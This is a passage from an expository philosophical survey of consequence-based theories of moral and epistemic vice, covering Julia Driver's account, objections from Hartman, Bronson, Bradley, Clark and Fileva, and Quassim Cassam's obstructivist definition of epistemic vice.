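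If Driver means that a virtue does good more often than harm, this trait is a virtue, because it helps 70% of the time. If she means that the good a virtue does must outweigh the harm, the trait is not a virtue and, by the mirror-image definition of vice, is a vice. Using the total or the average gives the same result here, because the average is the total divided by the number of exercises and is negative whenever the total is.

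O'Neill (2004), in *Consequences for Non-consequentialists*, describes Driver's theory in terms of frequency, saying that characters are good if they "typically (but not invariably)" produce good. Some of Driver's own remarks support this. Hume noticed that we sometimes complain that a person is "too good", and he inferred that benevolence must have some merit besides its usefulness, since we still regard it as a virtue when it goes too far. Driver's chapter *A Consequentialist Theory of Virtue* offers a simpler explanation, which is that benevolence can be useful "generally speaking", and therefore a virtue, while occasionally breaking down. Similarly, she says that people who are at a loss in unusual situations may still have the relevant virtue, just as a fishing rod can be resilient even though it would break under a steamroller.

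Driver is best read as judging a trait by how much good it produces, not merely by how often it succeeds or fails. "More good" most naturally refers to an amount, and she ranks virtues by how much good they systematically produce. Her example of generosity also suggests that the size of an effect matters, because the initial help does not make up for the later devastation. The example isn't decisive, since every gift in it might do more harm than good in the end, and generosity would then fail on either reading. But at one point Driver even treats "systematically" as equivalent to "overall", although Hartman and Bronson doubt that this is her considered view. On the best reading, then, the generosity in the example is a vice.

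Hartman and Bronson think that Driver should use averages rather than totals. They borrow an argument from Ben Bradley about which virtues are better than others. Suppose that people exercise wit 10,000 times and do 1 unit of good each time, while they exercise justice 100 times and do 50 units each time. Wit produces 10,000 units in total and justice 5,000, but it would be silly to conclude that wit is the better virtue just because people have more chances to be funny. Justice has the higher average, 50 units to 1. This is a good reason to rank virtues by their averages, but both traits count as virtues whether we use totals or averages.

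Hartman and Bronson also suggest that by "systematically" Driver means "on average". That fits less well with her main use for the word, which is to stop a fluke from making a trait a virtue or a vice. Suppose that a trait does 2 units of good on each of 999 occasions and then, through a freak accident, does 3,000 units of harm on the thousandth. The average is about −1, so one accident would make the trait a vice. If "systematically" means that the harm must also recur, the trait is not a vice, though its net harm would keep it from being a virtue. In the earlier example the harm recurs 300 times, so a freak accident could not explain it.

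Driver thinks it would be too demanding to require that a virtue do as much good as possible. She also does not require it to lead to the right action every time. She judges actions by their own consequences and traits by theirs, so the two judgments can differ, as they did for Adams's art lover at Chartres. Hartman and Bronson illustrate this with a sheriff who can satisfy a violent mob only by handing over an innocent vagrant. If handing him over would produce the most good, an act consequentialist must say that the sheriff ought to do it. But the dispositions that would allow someone to do such a thing do not generally help people flourish, so Driver can add that a sheriff who did it in character would be acting from a vice. This may explain some of the unease people feel about the case, though it will not satisfy anyone who thinks handing the man over is simply wrong.

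### Why only creatures with minds

Driver requires very little of a virtuous person's psychology, and in a later article, *Minimal virtue* (2016), she argues for requiring even less. But she still holds that a virtue or vice must be psychological. She imagines someone who smells so good that conflict dies down whenever they enter a room. The smell systematically does good, but it is not a moral virtue because it is not a trait of mind. Hartman notes that Driver leaves room for it to be a virtue in some other sense.

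Her reason is that only "creatures who have minds and characters" possess virtue, and calling it a character trait recognises this. Hartman and Bronson reply that this does not justify the restriction, because the person who smells good also has a mind and a character. Driver's evaluational externalism does not explain why only some of this person's beneficial features can be virtues. On that view, the value of a feature lies entirely in its effects, and a pleasant smell might prevent as many quarrels as tact does. Hartman and Bronson suspect that she adopted the restriction to match what people ordinarily think about virtue.

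Driver might appeal to the practical purpose of moral evaluation, as she does when she sets aside other possible worlds. Praise can encourage people to be tactful, but it can't do much about how they smell. However, people can change how they smell by wearing perfume, and Driver is willing to call Gage vicious even though perhaps no amount of criticism would have changed him. She might also say that "virtue" just means good character traits, much as Moore defined virtue to exclude a healthy appetite. That would be a reasonable use of the word, but it would not explain why a theory that judges everything by its effects should give character special treatment.

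As Driver states her theory, something without a mind cannot have a vice, however much harm it does. Someone who accepted her externalism but not this restriction could disagree.

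## Objections to Driver and the repaired versions, 2004–2023

In 2004 the journal *Utilitas* published comments on *Uneasy Virtue* by Onora O'Neill, John Skorupski and Michael Slote. In *Response to my Critics*, Driver (2004) observes that all three objected to her externalism. Slote was sympathetic to much of the rest. In *Driver's Virtues*, Slote (2004) accepts that the case for virtues of ignorance has force and suggests that some virtues of religious faith may be among them. But some of Driver's examples made him wonder whether a virtue needs a good motive as well as good effects, and many later critics have asked the same question.

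### When malice does good

Driver devised the best-known example herself. The Mutors are imaginary beings whose children live twice as long if someone beats them when they are exactly 5.57 years old. A few Mutors, the beaters, have an intense desire to beat children of that age and no other. Other Mutors bring their children to the beaters, who flog them purely for enjoyment. The beatings systematically do more good than harm, so the beaters' trait is a moral virtue by Driver's definition.

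Driver used an imaginary species because she thinks that all the moral virtues human beings actually have involve good intentions. She admits that the beaters' trait doesn't seem to be a virtue but, as Hartman explains, tries to show that this reaction is a mistake. Among humans, good intentions and good results go together so reliably that people come to think virtue requires good intentions. The beaters also remind us of human child abusers, whose traits do terrible harm. We then apply judgments formed about human beings to creatures for whom the facts are different.

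She adds that the Mutors value their beaters much as parents value a doctor who vaccinates their child. The parents want the doctor to do it quickly and well. They don't mind if he is thinking only about his income or his colleagues' esteem, as long as this makes no difference to the child.

Hartman replies that the example of the doctor does not help, because anyone who doubts that the beaters' trait is a moral virtue will also doubt that the doctor's selfishness is one. Parents may value a trait without thinking it a virtue of character, and Driver denies that a useful smell is a moral virtue. Hartman suggests instead that only dispositions to form good intentions are moral virtues, and that the beaters have a virtue of some lesser kind. Driver had objected that a similar proposal by Michael Stocker either reserves the word "virtue" for the best traits or serves no useful purpose. Hartman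 answers that it serves the same purpose as Driver's rule about smells, which is to fit what people ordinarily think. That seems fair, since Driver never gave the rule a better justification.

Hartman thinks the claim that our reactions are mistaken is about as hard to support as to refute, which leaves Driver with a difficulty. Hartman also describes two Mutors, one benevolent and one a beater, who are otherwise alike and whose traits do equal good on average. Driver has to say that neither is the better person.

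Calder extends the objection to any theory like Driver's or Bentham's. On such theories, benevolence would be a vice and maliciousness a virtue in the right circumstances, which Calder thinks conflicts with the very concepts of virtue and vice. These theories also leave out what the virtues are like in themselves. Calder prefers theories such as Aristotle's and Thomas Hurka's. For Hurka, a virtue is an intrinsically good attitude towards something good, so enjoying a child's pain could not be a virtue, whatever it led to. A consequentialist could accept this account of virtue and still judge actions by their results.

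But the Mutor example suggests only that a bad motive can be enough to make a trait bad even when the trait does good, not that a trait needs a bad motive to be a vice. Someone could condemn the beaters and still hold that the kind financial adviser has a vice because of what happens to her clients. He would just have to give up the claim that only bad effects can make a trait a vice.

### Vanity in the actual world

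Clark (2009), in *Aesop's Fox*, argues that Driver's account already requires changes to the real list of virtues. If so, Driver can't answer the Mutor case by saying that the Mutors don't exist and that the list is unlikely to change much. Clark relies mainly on a 1988 review by the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown, which found that people who overrate themselves, their control over events and their prospects do better in many ways than people with a balanced view. Overrating oneself tends to improve one's mood, and people in a good mood are more likely to help others, speak well of them and bargain without fighting. So mild vanity does good, and Driver should call it a virtue. This is especially awkward for her because her favorite virtue is modesty, which she defines as underrating oneself.

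Clark then describes how people maintain these illusions. They choose friends who don't outshine them at anything they care about. They forget criticism or decide it was inaccurate, and if they fail too often at something, they conclude it never mattered. In one study, people gave a partner generous credit just after a joint task but later claimed more of it for themselves.

Driver might say that vanity is a virtue and that these evasions are a separate trait, which may be a vice. Clark replies that the evasions sustain the vanity, so if they are a vice, this virtue depends on a vice. Clark compares separating the two to wanting metoprolol to steady the heart without the risk of fainting when one stands up quickly, even though the steadying causes the fainting. Driver might instead say that vanity is a moral virtue but an intellectual defect. Clark replies that she would then need to explain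 what value truth has apart from its benefits to people.

The argument is clever, but the evidence is weaker than the long list of studies suggests. Self-flattery improves people's moods, and good moods make people helpful, but this does not establish that vain people do more good overall, because vanity may also do harm that studies of mood would miss. Clark accepts that only a limited amount of illusion brings the benefits, and that egomaniacs are often careless of others. It is also much easier to change one's mind about slight vanity than about flogging children. Driver always said that we might be wrong about some virtues, and this could be one such case.

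Clark's evidence matters for the advisers too. People rarely give each other bad news, and when they do, they tend to be vague, which helps others keep thinking well of themselves. The kind adviser does this for her clients every day, and if Clark is right, they gain a real benefit that should be weighed against their lost pensions.

### Luck and nearby worlds

Ben Bradley objected in 2005 that Driver's theory makes too much depend on luck. In Hartman and Bronson's retelling of his main example, a man called Lucky is the only malicious person in his world. He sneezes whenever he tries to insult someone, birds block his bullets, and everyone takes his online abuse as irony. His malice never hurts anybody, so it isn't a vice by Driver's definition. The word "systematically" in her definition doesn't answer the objection, because Lucky's good fortune never runs out.

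Bradley gives two other examples. In a world where nobody is ever in need, helpful people never help anyone, so on Driver's account their helpfulness isn't a virtue. And if nobody has ever been super-benevolent, super-benevolence has done no good and isn't a virtue either. This last case is the least worrying of the three, since nobody has the trait and so Driver misjudges nobody's character.

One could count the effects people expect instead of the actual ones. Lucky presumably expects to hurt people, so his malice would be a vice again. Hartman and Bronson doubt that this covers the other two cases, because people may not expect anything from a trait that is never used or that nobody has. Counting expected effects would also bring the theory back towards Bentham's, and so excuse the adviser who believes in her coaching book.

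Bradley and Hartman prefer to count what a trait does in nearby possible worlds as well as in the actual one. A nearby possible world is a complete way things could have gone that differs only slightly from how they did go. Hartman defines a moral virtue as a psychological disposition that systematically produces good in a world and in the worlds close to it. A vice would be a disposition that systematically produces bad in those worlds. Lucky would have shot someone if the birds had flown a little higher, so his malice is a vice. Helpfulness is a virtue in the happy world as long as people there could easily have needed help.

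Driver had considered this idea and rejected it. She imagined Sally, whose high spirits do good because her mother brought her up well. A truck once nearly killed her mother. If it had, Sally's high spirits would have become disruptive, but it seems absurd to call them a vice for that reason. Hartman answers that without her mother's training, Sally would have had a different trait, because that training shaped the one she has. This looks right, and it means that the upbringings a person might have had don't count against her.

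Driver also had a practical reason for ignoring nearby worlds. She thinks moral evaluation should tell us whom we can rely on to do good in the actual world. Hartman argues that this aim is a reason to consider nearby worlds, and he illustrates the point with two racehorses. Thunder and Lightning have each won all five of their races, but Lightning is the fastest horse on the track, while Thunder is slow and wins because the leaders keep tripping. Anyone choosing between them for the sixth race should bet on Lightning. A record that depends on luck is a poor guide to the future, so to know whom to rely on, we should ask what effects a trait would have if luck changed.

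Driver can reply that the bettor cares about the races Lightning will actually run, and her speed is good evidence about those. Similarly, what would have happened can be evidence of a trait's future effects without being part of what a vice is. Driver already counts long-term effects, so she can prefer the trait that will go on doing good. Hartman answers that if the future doesn't exist, there are no such effects to count yet, so her theory ranks the two traits equally. A theory of vice should probably not depend on whether the future exists.

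Lucky is still a problem for her because his luck lasts his whole life. Counting consequences in nearby worlds solves this problem, but not the problem of the Mutors. Their biology is stable, so beating children at age 5.57 lengthens the children's lives in nearby worlds as well, and Hartman accepts that the beaters' trait remains a virtue. He also accepts that the new definition fits badly with Driver's view that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences. Someone who adopts the definition might do better to judge acts by their foreseeable consequences, or by their consequences in both the actual world and nearby ones.

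Hartman also objects that, on Driver's account, a person's character can depend on the luck of where she is. Jane Bennet, in *Pride and Prejudice*, thinks well of everyone. Driver considers this a virtue in rural England but says it would be a vice in Nazi Germany, where it would keep Jane from noticing injustice. Because the effects of other people's blind charity count too, Jane could acquire the vice in Germany without doing anything there. Her trust, modesty and readiness to forgive could also become vices. If she went somewhere with different conditions each day, her moral character might change daily.

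Hartman avoids this by evaluating each trait once, across the actual world and nearby possible worlds. But dropping contexts is enough to avoid the problem, and adding possible worlds contributes nothing. Without contexts, Hartman also loses Driver's explanation of how chastity could stop being a virtue. In their later chapter, Hartman and Bronson count that explanation among the attractions of Driver's theory, and they are willing to use contexts themselves. Bradley had suggested that a diplomat's honesty might be a virtue in one sense, because honesty generally does good, and a vice in another, because hers does harm. Hartman and Bronson reply that honesty might simply be a virtue in everyday life and not in diplomacy. That reply is hard to reconcile with the objection to Jane's changes of character.

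### Horribleland

Bradley's third objection is about how much good a virtue has to do. In an imagined place called Horribleland, food and other resources are scarce, earthquakes and floods never stop for long, and monsters roam around killing people. Even the best possible trait can reduce the suffering only a little. Suppose a woman there spends her life preventing suffering and prevents a great deal of it, though only a tiny part of the total. Bradley thinks it would be very implausible to deny that she is virtuous. But if a virtue must do more good than not, nobody in Horribleland has any virtues, and even compassion is a vice.

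Bradley therefore proposes a comparative definition. As Hartman and Bronson report it, a trait is a virtue if and only if it produces better consequences than the alternative traits in the relevant contrast class, the set of traits we are comparing it with. On this definition, compassion is a virtue in Horribleland because it produces better consequences there than indifference, spite and cruelty.

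The trait that usually does good but loses 0.4 units per exercise on average is a vice on the best reading of Driver. Bradley's definition can reverse that verdict, depending on which trait it is compared with. If the rival loses 1.0 units per exercise, the original trait is a virtue even though it does more harm than good, because people are 0.6 units better off per exercise with it than with the rival. It would not be a virtue compared with a trait that gains 0.5 units per exercise.

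If agreeing with clients is such a trait, it may be a virtue compared with selling them whatever pays the highest commission, but not compared with tactfully telling them the truth. The verdict therefore depends on which alternatives are relevant. The greedy adviser would want to be compared with swindlers. Bradley's definition allows that comparison and does not, by itself, give us a reason to prefer another.

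Hartman and Bronson think Driver can do without the new definition. On their reading, she already counts preventing harm as a good, so compassion is a virtue in Horribleland if it prevents more suffering than it causes. If compassion does harm on average even when we count the suffering it prevents, perhaps there are no virtues in Horribleland. Many philosophers who are not consequentialists also think that virtue depends partly on favorable circumstances.

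One might accuse them of inconsistency, since they would not let luck excuse Lucky's malice but would let bad luck spoil compassion. They answer that Horribleland's compassionate people are not unlucky in the relevant sense. An outcome is lucky only if it could easily have been otherwise, and Horribleland is presumably just as bad in nearby worlds. If it isn't, compassion does good in those worlds and can be a virtue.

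Their main reply is good, but it also relies on a comparison, because a person prevents suffering only if there would otherwise have been more of it. If people without the trait that loses 0.4 units would have had the rival that loses 1.0, the trait saves 0.6 units each time, and someone who counts prevention as good seems to have a reason to call it a virtue, as Bradley does. If they would have been candid instead, it saves nothing. Driver's "make a difference" requirement raises the same issue, because a difference has to be measured against some alternative. Bradley at least makes the comparison explicit. Hartman and Bronson also see other advantages in his definition. It might keep barely useful traits from counting as virtues, and it would avoid the conclusion, which Krister Bykvist pointed out to them, that everyone in Horribleland is a bad person.

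### The return of motive

None of these repairs requires a virtuous person to mean well. O'Neill thought this left Driver's account open to the novelist Ayn Rand's claim that selfishness is a virtue. According to *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?*, Driver replied that selfishness would have to systematically do more good than harm, and that the empirical claims needed to support this were "wildly implausible". But whether selfishness does good depends partly on a society's incentives. If a society punished bad behaviour reliably enough, a shrewd and thoroughly selfish person might behave well all his life.

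O'Neill also objected that Driver's account requires character traits to be real features of people. If we only ascribe mental states to people, her account may require more than we can know. Skorupski worried that on Driver's view a person might not be able to work out what she ought to do by thinking about it. Driver accepted this and saw nothing wrong with it.

In *What Even Consequentialists Should Say About the Virtues*, Luke Russell proposed a compromise on which either instrumental or intrinsic value is enough to make a trait a virtue. If we extend this to vice, the kind adviser's habit is a vice because of the harm it does, and Lucky's malice can be one because it is bad in itself. The beaters' trait would then seem to be both a virtue and a vice. This is untidy, but it may describe our feelings about the beaters better than either verdict alone.

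Driver and Slote both claim that their theories fit ordinary judgments about virtue. Feltz and Cokely (2013) tested this in four experiments in *Virtue or consequences*, and they describe three of them in *Diversity and Disagreement* (2024). In one of these, each participant read a short description of Pat, who has an unnamed character trait. Depending on the version, exercising the trait led to good things 100%, 51%, 10% or 0% of the time, and to bad things the rest of the time. The good things included others trusting Pat and feeling protected, and the bad things included people feeling humiliated and unsafe. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they agreed that Pat's trait is a virtue. The more often the trait did good, the more they agreed, and the relation was strong and roughly linear.

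Participants may have assumed that Pat knew about the consequences, or guessed Pat's motives from them. Feltz and Cokely therefore ran a version in which Pat was often unaware of the consequences, through no fault of Pat's, and found the same pattern. In a further version, Pat never knew about them. One group read that the trait made Pat want to help others, and another that it made Pat indifferent to others. In both groups, agreement still rose with the share of good results. Answers also tended to vary with participants' emotional stability in all three experiments, but personality explained only 1–3% of the variation in the ratings.

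Feltz and Cokely conclude that neither a pure theory of motives nor a pure theory of consequences captures what people think, but that external factors matter vastly more to them than internal ones. This weakens Slote's claim to have common sense on his side, but it gives Driver only limited support. As Feltz and Cokely acknowledge, the results don't show that either theory is false, since most people could be wrong about virtue. Indifference is also a fairly mild failing, and the groups described in the book did not read about a Pat who enjoyed hurting people, so we can learn little about the Mutors from their answers. The descriptions varied how often the trait did good without saying how much good it did, so the trait that usually helps but loses 0.4 units on average remains untested. Finally, participants judged whether a trait was a virtue, and those who denied that it was did not thereby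 call it a vice.

The experiments also asked about Pat's trait rather than about Pat. Iskra Fileva thinks this difference explains much of the dispute. In *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* (2023), Fileva argues that consequences, or at any rate objective reasons, determine which dispositions we should encourage, while motives determine whether a particular person is virtuous. We will happily reward a researcher who cures cancer only to outshine an envied colleague, but we need not think him virtuous. To be virtuous, he would have to be moved by the reasons that make a cure worth having, such as the good it does for patients.

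Fileva allows that a person can be neither virtuous nor vicious. The researcher is minimally decent if he would never harm anyone to get ahead, but callous if he would do so whenever it suited him. His callousness would stay hidden if his interests and everyone else's happened to coincide for his whole career, but it would still be a vice. A devil who keeps trying to hurt a woman is vicious for the same sort of reason, even if God always thwarts him so that she ends up better off. On this account, unlike the nearby-worlds definition, the devil is vicious whether or not God might easily have let him succeed.

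Fileva also argues that Driver implicitly gives motives a role in virtue, since Driver concedes that traits with good intentions may be the "best traits". This seems to be a misreading. In the passage Fileva quotes, Driver is supposing that good intentions lead to better consequences, so the traits are best because of their effects. Fileva argues more persuasively that we gain little by insisting that a reliably useful but selfish person is virtuous, because we can encourage his behaviour without saying so.

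Good motives aren't enough for virtue either. Fileva imagines a parent who beats her children, though she has no wish to, because everyone in her time believes that responsible parents do. Her disposition isn't a virtue, but Fileva suggests that it may not be a vice if she is blameless. The adviser who trusts her coaching book is in much the same position. On this account, the greedy adviser is callous and has a vice. The damage that the adviser with the book does is a good reason to discourage her habit and to stop others from learning it, but it does not by itself make her vicious.

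## Epistemic vice as an obstacle to knowledge, 1987–2019

Driver's critics mostly argued about moral vices, such as malice and callousness. A parallel argument about vices of thinking had begun in 1987. Few people suspect the gullible of bad motives, so gullibility looks like a promising example of a vice that requires none. A theory that considers only effects ought to account for gullibility more easily than for the Mutors.

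The argument belongs to virtue epistemology, the part of the theory of knowledge that evaluates thinkers as well as their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* lists Lorraine Code, James Montmarquet, Jonathan Kvanvig and Linda Zagzebski among the field's important early contributors. They found Ernest Sosa's approach promising but thought he gave too little attention to virtues such as responsibility and conscientiousness. Most people in the field went on to write more about virtues than vices. Cassam thinks the vices are arguably more important, because few people are model thinkers.

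### Counting true and false beliefs

On the simplest consequence-based account, an epistemic vice is a trait that systematically produces mostly false beliefs. Dolin attributes this view to Driver, who adapted her moral theory by replacing good and bad effects with true and false beliefs. On this view, gullibility is a vice, whatever a person's motives, because people who believe everything they hear end up with many false beliefs.

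The word "mostly" causes a problem. Suppose careless people are right about 60 questions in every 100, because many everyday questions are easy, while careful people are right about 90. Careless people end up with 30 fewer true beliefs, but most of the beliefs that carelessness produces are still true, so on a strict reading it is not a vice. One could fix this the way Bradley repaired Driver's moral theory, by comparing carelessness with the alternatives.

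In *Epistemic virtue*, Montmarquet (1987) asks us to imagine that an evil demon, like the one in Descartes, has secretly rigged our world so that people get to the truth most reliably by being lazy, careless and closed-minded. Montmarquet thinks we would not conclude that these traits "are and have always been virtues". If so, leading to the truth cannot be what makes a trait a virtue, and by the same reasoning, leading away from it cannot be what makes a trait a vice.

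Cassam imagines two brothers living in the demon's world. Galileo is careful and thorough but usually wrong, while Schmalileo is negligent and closed-minded but usually right. If minds are judged only by their proportion of true beliefs, Schmalileo has the better mind.

The brothers resemble the Mutors, since in both stories a bad trait has good effects. But the Mutors who beat children enjoy hurting them, so anyone who denies that they are virtuous can point to their motive. Schmalileo may want the truth as much as his brother does but be sloppy about looking for it. Adding a rule about bad motives to the false-belief account would therefore not explain what is wrong with him.

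Driver could accept the result, since she already allows that people may be wrong about some virtues. But the demon would make us wrong about nearly every intellectual virtue at once, which is harder to accept.

Heather Battaly, who sorts theories of vice into effect-based and motivation-based models, allows for both kinds of vice. Cassam notes that she recognises some intellectual vices for which people deserve blame and others for which they do not. The first kind involve bad motives, such as wanting to believe whatever is easiest, and the second kind are bad because of their effects. A man who ignores his doctor could have the first kind if he does so because her news is unwelcome, or the second if he can't tell doctors from quacks. This seems sensible, but it doesn't help with Schmalileo, whose carelessness has good effects and whose motives are also good if he sincerely wants the truth.

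### Oliver and responsible inquiry

Cassam's first theory, in 2016, still focused on consequences but changed which ones count. His main example is an imaginary man called Oliver, who spends much of his spare time reading about the attacks of 11 September 2001 and considers himself something of an expert. Oliver believes that government agents brought down the World Trade Center with explosives. He cites traces of explosive in the debris, though there were none, and an article from a conspiracy website that claims to prove aircraft could not have brought the towers down.

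Cassam thinks that listing these reasons does not really explain Oliver's belief, because the reasons are so bad that they need explaining too. Oliver finds them convincing because of the kind of thinker he is. He trusts websites and talk radio far too much and engineers far too little, and he takes expert refutations as further evidence of the plot. He is gullible about some sources and cynical about others, and he lacks discernment, which Cassam regards as the virtue between gullibility and cynicism.

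Cassam generalises from Oliver's case to define intellectual character vices as character traits that "impede effective and responsible inquiry". Inquiry is the attempt to find things out. It is effective if it tends to produce knowledge, and responsible if the inquirer follows the evidence and takes proper care. Cassam compares responsible inquiry with responsible driving, which also takes knowledge, skill and the right attitude. Oliver asks good questions about who planned the attacks and whether fire could have destroyed the towers. His gullibility is a vice because it makes him bad at answering them.

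This definition may be circular. If a responsible inquiry is simply one that an intellectually virtuous person would conduct, we can't use it to explain virtue and vice. Cassam replies that we can describe both halves of the definition without appealing to virtue or vice. This works for "effective", which he explains through knowledge, but less well for "responsible", because one of the obligations he mentions is not to be negligent, and negligence is on his own list of vices. Dolin suspects that this is why Cassam later dropped the definition.

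Cassam's main argument against motive-based accounts also relies on Oliver. Zagzebski thinks that a desire for knowledge underlies all the intellectual virtues, which suggests that people with intellectual vices lack it. But Oliver seems to have this desire, since he gives up his evenings to research. He also doesn't want to believe whatever is easiest, since accepting the official report would be much less work. Cassam says that gullible people want to believe what is true, like the rest of us, so Oliver's fault is in how he tries to find out what is true.

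In a review of Cassam's later book, *Vices of the Mind*, Tanesini (2020) answers that we should not take people's word for their motives, because a person's real motive is whatever makes sense of his behaviour, and it may be hidden from him. An arrogant man may sincerely think he loves the truth, although his bullying makes more sense if he wants to keep other people from succeeding. Tanesini suggests that the gullible man is driven by wanting to believe what others tell him.

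This is convincing about the bully but less so about the gullible. A man's habit of believing what he hears is not much evidence that he wants to believe it, since he may just be bad at spotting liars. Oliver would also need a more complicated wish, because he believes strangers on the internet but not engineers. Perhaps he wants to feel that he knows something other people don't. Many conspiracy theorists may want that, but if Oliver didn't, his inquiries would go just as badly and he would still be gullible.

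### Whether gullibility explains anything

O'Neill had objected that Driver's account needs character traits to be real features of people. The problem is more serious for Cassam, because he uses traits to explain what people believe. Situationists argue that we overrate character and that circumstances do more to explain behaviour. One of them, Mark Alfano, extends this argument to thinking, citing experiments in which people reasoned more creatively and flexibly after something trivial improved their mood, such as being given candy or watching a comedy.

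Cassam replies that Alfano may be right about virtues, which are rare anyway, but that a change in the weather would not cure Oliver. He supports this with psychological research on real conspiracy theorists. Viren Swami and colleagues found that the best predictor of believing one conspiracy theory is believing others. In one study, they invented a conspiracy theory about the success of the energy drink Red Bull and tested it in Austria, where people who believed in paranormal phenomena were more likely to believe it. Martin Bruder and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure a general "conspiracy mentality" and found that it was related to, but distinct from, paranoid thinking and belief in the paranormal.

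These findings suggest that some people have a lasting tendency to believe in conspiracies, but they give less support to the idea that vices such as gullibility explain it. Saying that a man is the type who believes conspiracy theories does little to explain why he believes a particular one. Cassam hypothesises that the tendency comes from deeper vices, but admits that the research did not test this. Swami's group also linked conspiracist thinking to curiosity, an active imagination and a liking for new ideas, which usually count as virtues. Cassam says that these traits become vices when good judgement does not restrain them. If he is right, an observer cannot tell whether a trait is a vice or a virtue by looking at that trait alone.

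On Cassam's account, a person can have a vice without showing it in every area of life. Oliver may judge mortgages sensibly and still be gullible. Likewise, the kind financial adviser may argue fiercely with her brother about politics and still habitually agree with clients.

A different challenge comes from cases in which a vice seems to help someone gain knowledge. The journalist Louis Heren advised reporters interviewing a politician to ask themselves why "this lying bastard" was lying to them. If this is a prejudice against politicians, it might well lead to knowledge. Cassam replies that if Heren had learned from long experience that politicians lie, his rule was a sound generalisation and not a prejudice. He adds that a reporter who merely dislikes politicians doesn't know that they are lying, even when they are, because his dislike gives him no good reason to think so.

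Cassam answers most apparent counterexamples by saying either that the helpful trait is not really the vice or that what it produces is not really knowledge. Both answers are plausible about Heren. But if one or the other is always available, it is very hard for evidence to show that a vice does good, and a theory about consequences should allow for that possibility.

### The definition of 2019

In *Vice Ontology*, Cassam (2017) already discussed attitudes and ways of thinking alongside character traits, and complained that philosophers had no agreed list of epistemic vices. In *The Anatomy of Vice*, the opening chapter of his 2019 book *Vices of the Mind*, he dropped the phrase about responsible inquiry and defined vices by their effects on knowledge, a new theory he called obstructivism.

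Cassam's chapter begins with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, and other senior officers argued that pacifying the country would take at least 300,000 troops. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, insisted on fewer than 40,000. When looting broke out in Baghdad, the army lacked the resources to stop it. Cassam relies on the journalist Thomas Ricks, who blamed arrogance and imperviousness to evidence, but he doesn't try to settle whether Ricks was right. If he was, Rumsfeld missed out on knowledge that Shinseki had to offer because he was too arrogant to listen.

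On Cassam's full definition, an epistemic vice is a character trait, attitude or way of thinking that systematically obstructs people in gaining, keeping or sharing knowledge, and that is "blameworthy or otherwise reprehensible".

The first condition covers more than Driver's account, which counts only character traits as vices. Closed-mindedness is a character trait. Prejudice is usually an attitude towards something in particular, and someone can be prejudiced against one group without being a prejudiced person in general. Wishful thinking is a third kind, something nearly everyone does now and then, when their desires influence a conclusion more than the evidence does. Some vices belong to more than one kind. Arrogance, for example, can be an attitude or a character trait. If a person is arrogant about chess and humble about everything else, it can be clear that his attitude to chess is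 arrogant but unclear whether he is an arrogant person.

Cassam thinks none of the three kinds of vice is always the basic one. To explain what a wishful thinker is, you have to mention wishful thinking. But closed-minded thinking is the thinking a closed-minded person would do, so in this case the trait is more basic. He is willing to add further kinds if someone finds a failing that meets the other conditions. He finds no decisive reason against counting cognitive biases, such as the tendency to look for evidence that confirms what one already thinks, as vices.

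Vices also differ in how often a person must display them to count as having them. Cassam thinks that a closed-minded person has to be closed-minded fairly consistently and about many subjects, whereas a gullible person need not be taken in every time (Beatson, Joly Chock and colleagues, 2019, *Exploring Epistemic Vices*). In *Quassim Cassam, Vices of the Mind*, Samaržija (2019) compares gullibility with cruelty, since a single act of gross cruelty is enough for us to call someone cruel.

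### How a vice gets in the way

Arrogance makes it harder to gain knowledge because arrogant people don't listen. Prejudice can do so even when the evidence is in plain view, as when a witness to a crime identifies the wrong man because she expected someone like him to be the criminal. Vices can also make people lose knowledge. *The Anatomy of Vice* describes an intelligence analyst who knows that Iraq has no weapons of mass destruction, but loses that knowledge when he believes an obviously untrustworthy source who says it has them. Sharing knowledge can fail because of either the listener or the speaker. Rumsfeld would not listen to Shinseki, but an expert may also be so arrogant, obscure or long-winded that nobody can bear to listen to him.

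Cassam thinks that a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it with reasonable confidence, and she has a right to that confidence. She need not be certain, but she must be prepared to rely on the belief when she decides what to do. She has a right to her confidence only if she used a reliable method and has a rational basis for her belief. A vice can therefore obstruct knowledge by interfering with the truth of a belief, the person's confidence in it or her right to that confidence.

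People seldom list underconfidence as a vice, but it makes them give up true, well-founded beliefs. In *Vices of the Mind*, an interview with Marshall, Cassam describes how people can lose confidence. Many parents were sure that the MMR vaccine was safe until they heard false stories linking it to autism. The vaccine was as safe as before, and the evidence for its safety was as good, but these parents no longer knew it was safe because they were no longer confident that it was.

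The most familiar obstacle to knowledge is false belief, the effect that Driver counts. Rumsfeld, for example, was wrongly confident that a small force would be enough.

Cassam and Driver disagree most about the lack of justification. Suppose a dogmatic man picked up mostly true opinions from his parents and would have clung to them just as hard if they had been false. On the false-belief account, his dogmatism does no harm, and if most dogmatic people were like him, dogmatism would not be a vice. Dolin explains that Cassam would still count it as one, because a dogmatically held belief is unjustified and so is not knowledge.

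This difference matters for the financial advisers. Imagine a client whose plan happens to be a good one. The kind adviser agrees with him, as she agrees with everyone, and he leaves with a true belief. Judged by true and false beliefs alone, she has done him no harm. But if he is confident of his plan only because she praised it, and she would have praised any plan, then he has no right to his confidence. On Cassam's account, he doesn't know that the plan is good. (He might know it anyway, of course, if he did his own sums.)

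Like Driver, Cassam uses "systematically" to allow for exceptions. He needs this qualification because dogmatism can look useful. Samaržija describes Cassam's discussion of Saul Kripke and Thomas Kuhn. On a view Samaržija credits to Kripke, dogmatically refusing to consider astrology can protect what we know from arguments we could not answer. Kuhn held that scientists do their normal work dogmatically. Cassam replies that this is firmness, a justified trust in one's main beliefs, because scientists eventually change their theories when the evidence turns against them and true dogmatists would not.

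Some people would rather not know certain things. Adopted children sometimes choose not to find out who their biological parents are, and a client who has set his heart on his cousin's restaurant may not want to hear about its accounts. The kind adviser might say she is respecting his wishes by keeping quiet. Cassam replies that epistemic vices obstruct the knowledge people want as well as the knowledge they don't. Someone who cannot bear to disappoint anybody will also keep quiet when the client badly needs to be told.

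In *The Anatomy of Vice*, Cassam says that epistemic vices by nature harm their owners as knowers. This fits Rumsfeld and Oliver better than the kind adviser, who may know exactly what will happen to the restaurant. Her habit obstructs the sharing of knowledge, so it is her client who goes without. Since Cassam counts obscurity and long-windedness as vices largely because of what they do to listeners, he should probably accept that harming other people's knowledge is enough to make a trait an epistemic vice.

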